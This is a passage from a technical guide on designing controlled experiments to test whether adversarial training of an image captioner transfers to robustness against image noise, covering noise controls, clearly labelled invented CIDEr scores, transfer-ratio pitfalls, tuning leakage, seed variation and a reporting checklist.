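Random-sign noise is the most useful control because it changes each pixel by the same amount as FGSM and differs only in direction. At 8/255, both perturbations of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph have a length of 12.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, ignoring pixels that hit the end of the range.

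| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Random-sign noise against ordinary training | Training on altered pixels of this size |
| One-step against random-sign noise | Choosing the direction with the gradient |
| Multi-step against one-step | Searching harder for the worst case |
| One-step against Gaussian augmentation | Nothing single, but it shows whether an attack beats simple noise |

A random start before the FGSM step would upset the match in length between the perturbation and the noise control. *Make Some Noise* (2022), which introduced N-FGSM, points out that earlier methods made the noise and the attack share one budget, so more of one meant less of the other. If the one-step captioner needs a random start to avoid collapse, the noise control should have the same average length as the finished perturbation. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*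 (2023) matched two kinds of training noise by length on CIFAR-10. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 per value has a typical length of 0.1 × √(3,072/3) = 3.2, so the researchers paired it with noise drawn from a ball of radius 3.2.

### Controls that researchers have already run

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the random-sign control on handwritten digits in 2014. They also trained a network with uniform noise between −ε and +ε, but it misclassified 90.4% of FGSM images, no better than a network with ordinary training. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they don't reliably produce the hard cases that adversarial training selects.

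Kurakin and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet. These are the accuracies in percent, with FGSM at eight levels out of 255 as the test:

| Training | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.8 | 37.9 |
| Random-sign noise | 76.5 | 35.0 |
| Random normal noise | 76.6 | 34.4 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| FGSM | 74.9 | 85.3 |

Label leaking inflates the last figure but not the one in the row above it. The step towards the least likely class beats random-sign noise by 41 points, so the step's direction accounts for the whole gain against FGSM. Neither experiment tested the noise-trained networks on blurred or dark images, so the experiments can't show what causes a gain on image noise.

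Kireev and colleagues came closer to the full design because they kept the network and schedule the same when comparing ordinary, noise and adversarial training. They also included a control that penalises large gradients, which tests whether a flatter loss is enough. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this control gained about four points over ordinary training, while the better form of adversarial training gained nearly nine. A flatter loss could therefore explain some of the benefit, but probably not all. The experiments included no random-sign control and no photographs with real camera noise.

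### Five captioners under five conditions

Each captioner then describes clean photographs, the same photographs under FGSM and under a strong attack, photographs with generated corruptions, and real degraded photographs. The CIDEr scores in this table are invented:

| Training (invented scores) | Clean | FGSM | Strong attack | Generated corruption | Real degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 110 | 80 | 5 | 75 | 70 |
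| Random-sign noise | 109 | 82 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 108 | 83 | 6 | 85 | 75 |
| One-step | 104 | 101 | 8 | 79 | 71 |
| Multi-step | 98 | 85 | 45 | 77 | 68 |

For the real photographs, the clean score should come from sharp shots of the same scenes. To stay small, the table uses the scores of the clean test photographs instead, on the assumption that the sharp shots would score the same.

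The raw gain is a captioner's score minus the ordinary captioner's score in the same condition. The net gain also subtracts the change in clean score:

$$\text{net gain} = \big(S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{condition}} - S^{\text{ordinary}}_{\text{condition}}\big) - \big(S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{clean}} - S^{\text{ordinary}}_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Under generated corruption, the one-step captioner has a raw gain of 79 − 75 = 4. Its clean score fell by 6, so its net gain is 4 + 6 = 10. The transfer ratio compares the net gain on image noise with the net gain under the strong attack:

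$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{net gain on image noise}}{\text{net gain under the strong attack}}$$

These are the raw gains, with the net gains in brackets. The last column uses generated corruption as the image noise:

| Training (invented scores) | FGSM | Strong attack | Generated corruption | Real degraded | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-sign noise | +2 (+3) | 0 (+1) | +5 (+6) | +2 (+3) | 6.0 |
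| Gaussian augmentation | +3 (+5) | +1 (+3) | +10 (+12) | +5 (+7) | 4.0 |
| One-step | +21 (+27) | +3 (+9) | +4 (+10) | +1 (+7) | 1.1 |
| Multi-step | +5 (+17) | +40 (+52) | +2 (+14) | −2 (+10) | 0.27 |

### When the transfer ratio misleads

Random-sign noise has the highest ratio in the table, 6 divided by 1, even though this captioner has no robustness to transfer. If its score under the strong attack had been 3 instead of 5, the ratio would have been −6, and with a score of 4 it would have been undefined.

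The one-step captioner's ratio is four times the multi-step captioner's for a similar reason. It gained little under the strong attack, and six of its nine net points come from being worse on clean photographs. Subtracting the clean change assumes that a captioner that loses six points on clean photographs would also lose six under attack. That can't happen here, because the ordinary captioner scores only five points under that attack.

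The transfer ratio can also look good when both gains are negative. A captioner with net gains of −10 under the attack and −10 on noise has a transfer ratio of 1.

A weak attack distorts the ratio in the other direction. Suppose the tester's strong attack gets stuck and leaves the one-step captioner at 60 instead of 8. The captioner's net gain becomes 61, its ratio falls to 0.16, and a captioner that merely fits FGSM now looks robust to attacks but not to noise. To detect weak attacks, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in the defended model and checking whether the attack finds them. According to the paper, this test could have exposed eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

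The ratio is worth calculating only when the net gain under the strong attack is clearly above zero and the raw gain is also positive. Even then, readers need both gains as well as the ratio. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* similarly holds that a useful intervention should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. The multi-step captioner fails this condition on real photographs because its captions are two points worse than the ordinary captioner's, even though its net gain is 10.

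### Reading the patterns

| Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|
| Large gain under FGSM, little or none under the strong attack | A fit to the attack |
| Large gain under the strong attack, no higher score on image noise | Robustness confined to the budget |
| Large gain under the strong attack, and a higher score on image noise than both ordinary training and random-sign noise | Transfer to noise |
| Higher score on image noise than ordinary training, but no higher than random-sign noise | A plain augmentation effect |

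The one-step captioner in the example fits two rows. Its 21-point gain under FGSM shrinks to 3 under the strong attack, so most of that gain comes from fitting to the attack. Its 4-point gain on generated corruption is an augmentation effect, because random-sign noise produced a 5-point gain without using a gradient. The multi-step captioner is close to the second row, since it gained 40 points under attack but only 2 on generated corruption, and it lost points on real photographs.

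If the gains had transferred, the multi-step captioner might have scored 90 on generated corruption and 80 on real photographs, beating both ordinary training and random-sign noise by at least eight points. That would show that the gradient-chosen direction helped. It wouldn't prove that resistance to attacks was the reason, since the networks of Kireev and colleagues that did best on corruptions had trained at a much smaller budget than is usual for resisting attacks. Training at several budgets would help by showing whether the score on noise rises with the score under attack.

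### Tuning on the test noise

Adversarial training, unlike ordinary training, requires the researcher to choose a budget. Suppose seven budgets give equally good captioners, whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 CIDEr points. If the researcher picks the captioner that scores best on the test noise, its score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. Researchers should give each method a similar number of tries and choose among the results using photographs and corruptions that don't appear in the final test.

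Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets on the 15 test corruptions, then repeated the search on the four extra ones. For three forms of adversarial training on two datasets, both searches gave the same best budget in five of six cases, and in the sixth the final accuracy didn't change. Tuning on the test corruptions therefore did little harm there, though the extra corruptions closely resemble the test ones. The best budget also differed greatly between corruptions. With a limit on total length, it was 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, so a researcher who tunes on noise may choose a poor budget for other corruptions.

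The choice of checkpoint can create a gain by itself. Ponnock compared two ways of training a Vision Transformer with a teacher network, and stopped each run when clean accuracy levelled off. With one of the methods, runs that differed only in random seed stopped anywhere from epoch 145 to epoch 290. In the run that stopped first, the share of accuracy retained on shifted photographs was 5.8 points lower than with the other method. After the full 300 epochs, the difference was 0.4 points.

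The simplest safeguard is to train all five captioners on the same full schedule and test the final weights, as Kireev and colleagues did. If the one-step captioner collapses during training, the collapse is part of the result. A team that prefers to select a checkpoint should use the same selection rule for all five captioners and apply it to photographs that are not in the test set.

### One seed, and unequal clean scores

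A single run of each captioner can't separate the effect of training from random variation between runs, which is larger in some conditions than in others. Over three seeds, one of Kireev and colleagues' adversarial methods had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM with random starts had a standard deviation of 5.33 points under AutoAttack. With a spread that large, the 95% interval around the average would be about ±13 points for three runs and about ±7 for five.

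The tester should train all five captioners with the same seeds, calculate each gain within a seed, and then average across seeds. Five seeds mean 25 training runs, which is a lot for a large captioner. A team that can't do that many runs could use a smaller model for the comparison, but it wouldn't know whether the result holds for the large one. Either approach still needs the paired bootstrap over the photographs.

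Unequal clean scores are harder to fix. The net gain treats one clean point as worth one point everywhere, which is only a rough assumption. One can also compare the adversarially trained captioner with an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary one that has the same clean score. Ponnock used this method too, but found that it adds its own error. Two checkpoints with clean accuracies of 87.10% and 87.18% differed by 2.0 points in the share of that accuracy they kept on shifted photographs, apparently because one was midway through its training schedule and the other had finished. Differences of that size in a matched comparison therefore deserve little weight.

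### What a report must state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed published guidance on testing defences. The researchers ask for a claim precise enough that an experiment could contradict it, for tests with parts of the defence removed, and for attacks other than the one used in training. For defences meant to work generally, they also recommend testing on common corruptions and on Gaussian noise of increasing strength. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item.

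They also urge researchers to release their code and the exact models they tested. In one review of published defences, the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

For a claim that adversarial training helps a captioner with image noise, a report should state:

- the claim itself and the smallest gain that would count, both written down before training
- the data, starting weights, frozen parts, number of updates, share of altered photographs and training time for each captioner
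- the budget, the pixel scale, the σ of the Gaussian noise, and whether noise came before or after resizing
- how the researchers chose the budget, σ and checkpoint, on which photographs, and how many settings they tried for each method
- the attack's steps, restarts, losses and reference captions, with evidence that it can find errors in these models
- the clean score and the score in every condition, for each seed and each corruption separately
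- the raw and net gains with their intervals, next to any transfer ratio
- where to find the code, the weights, the degraded photographs and the captions that each model wrote
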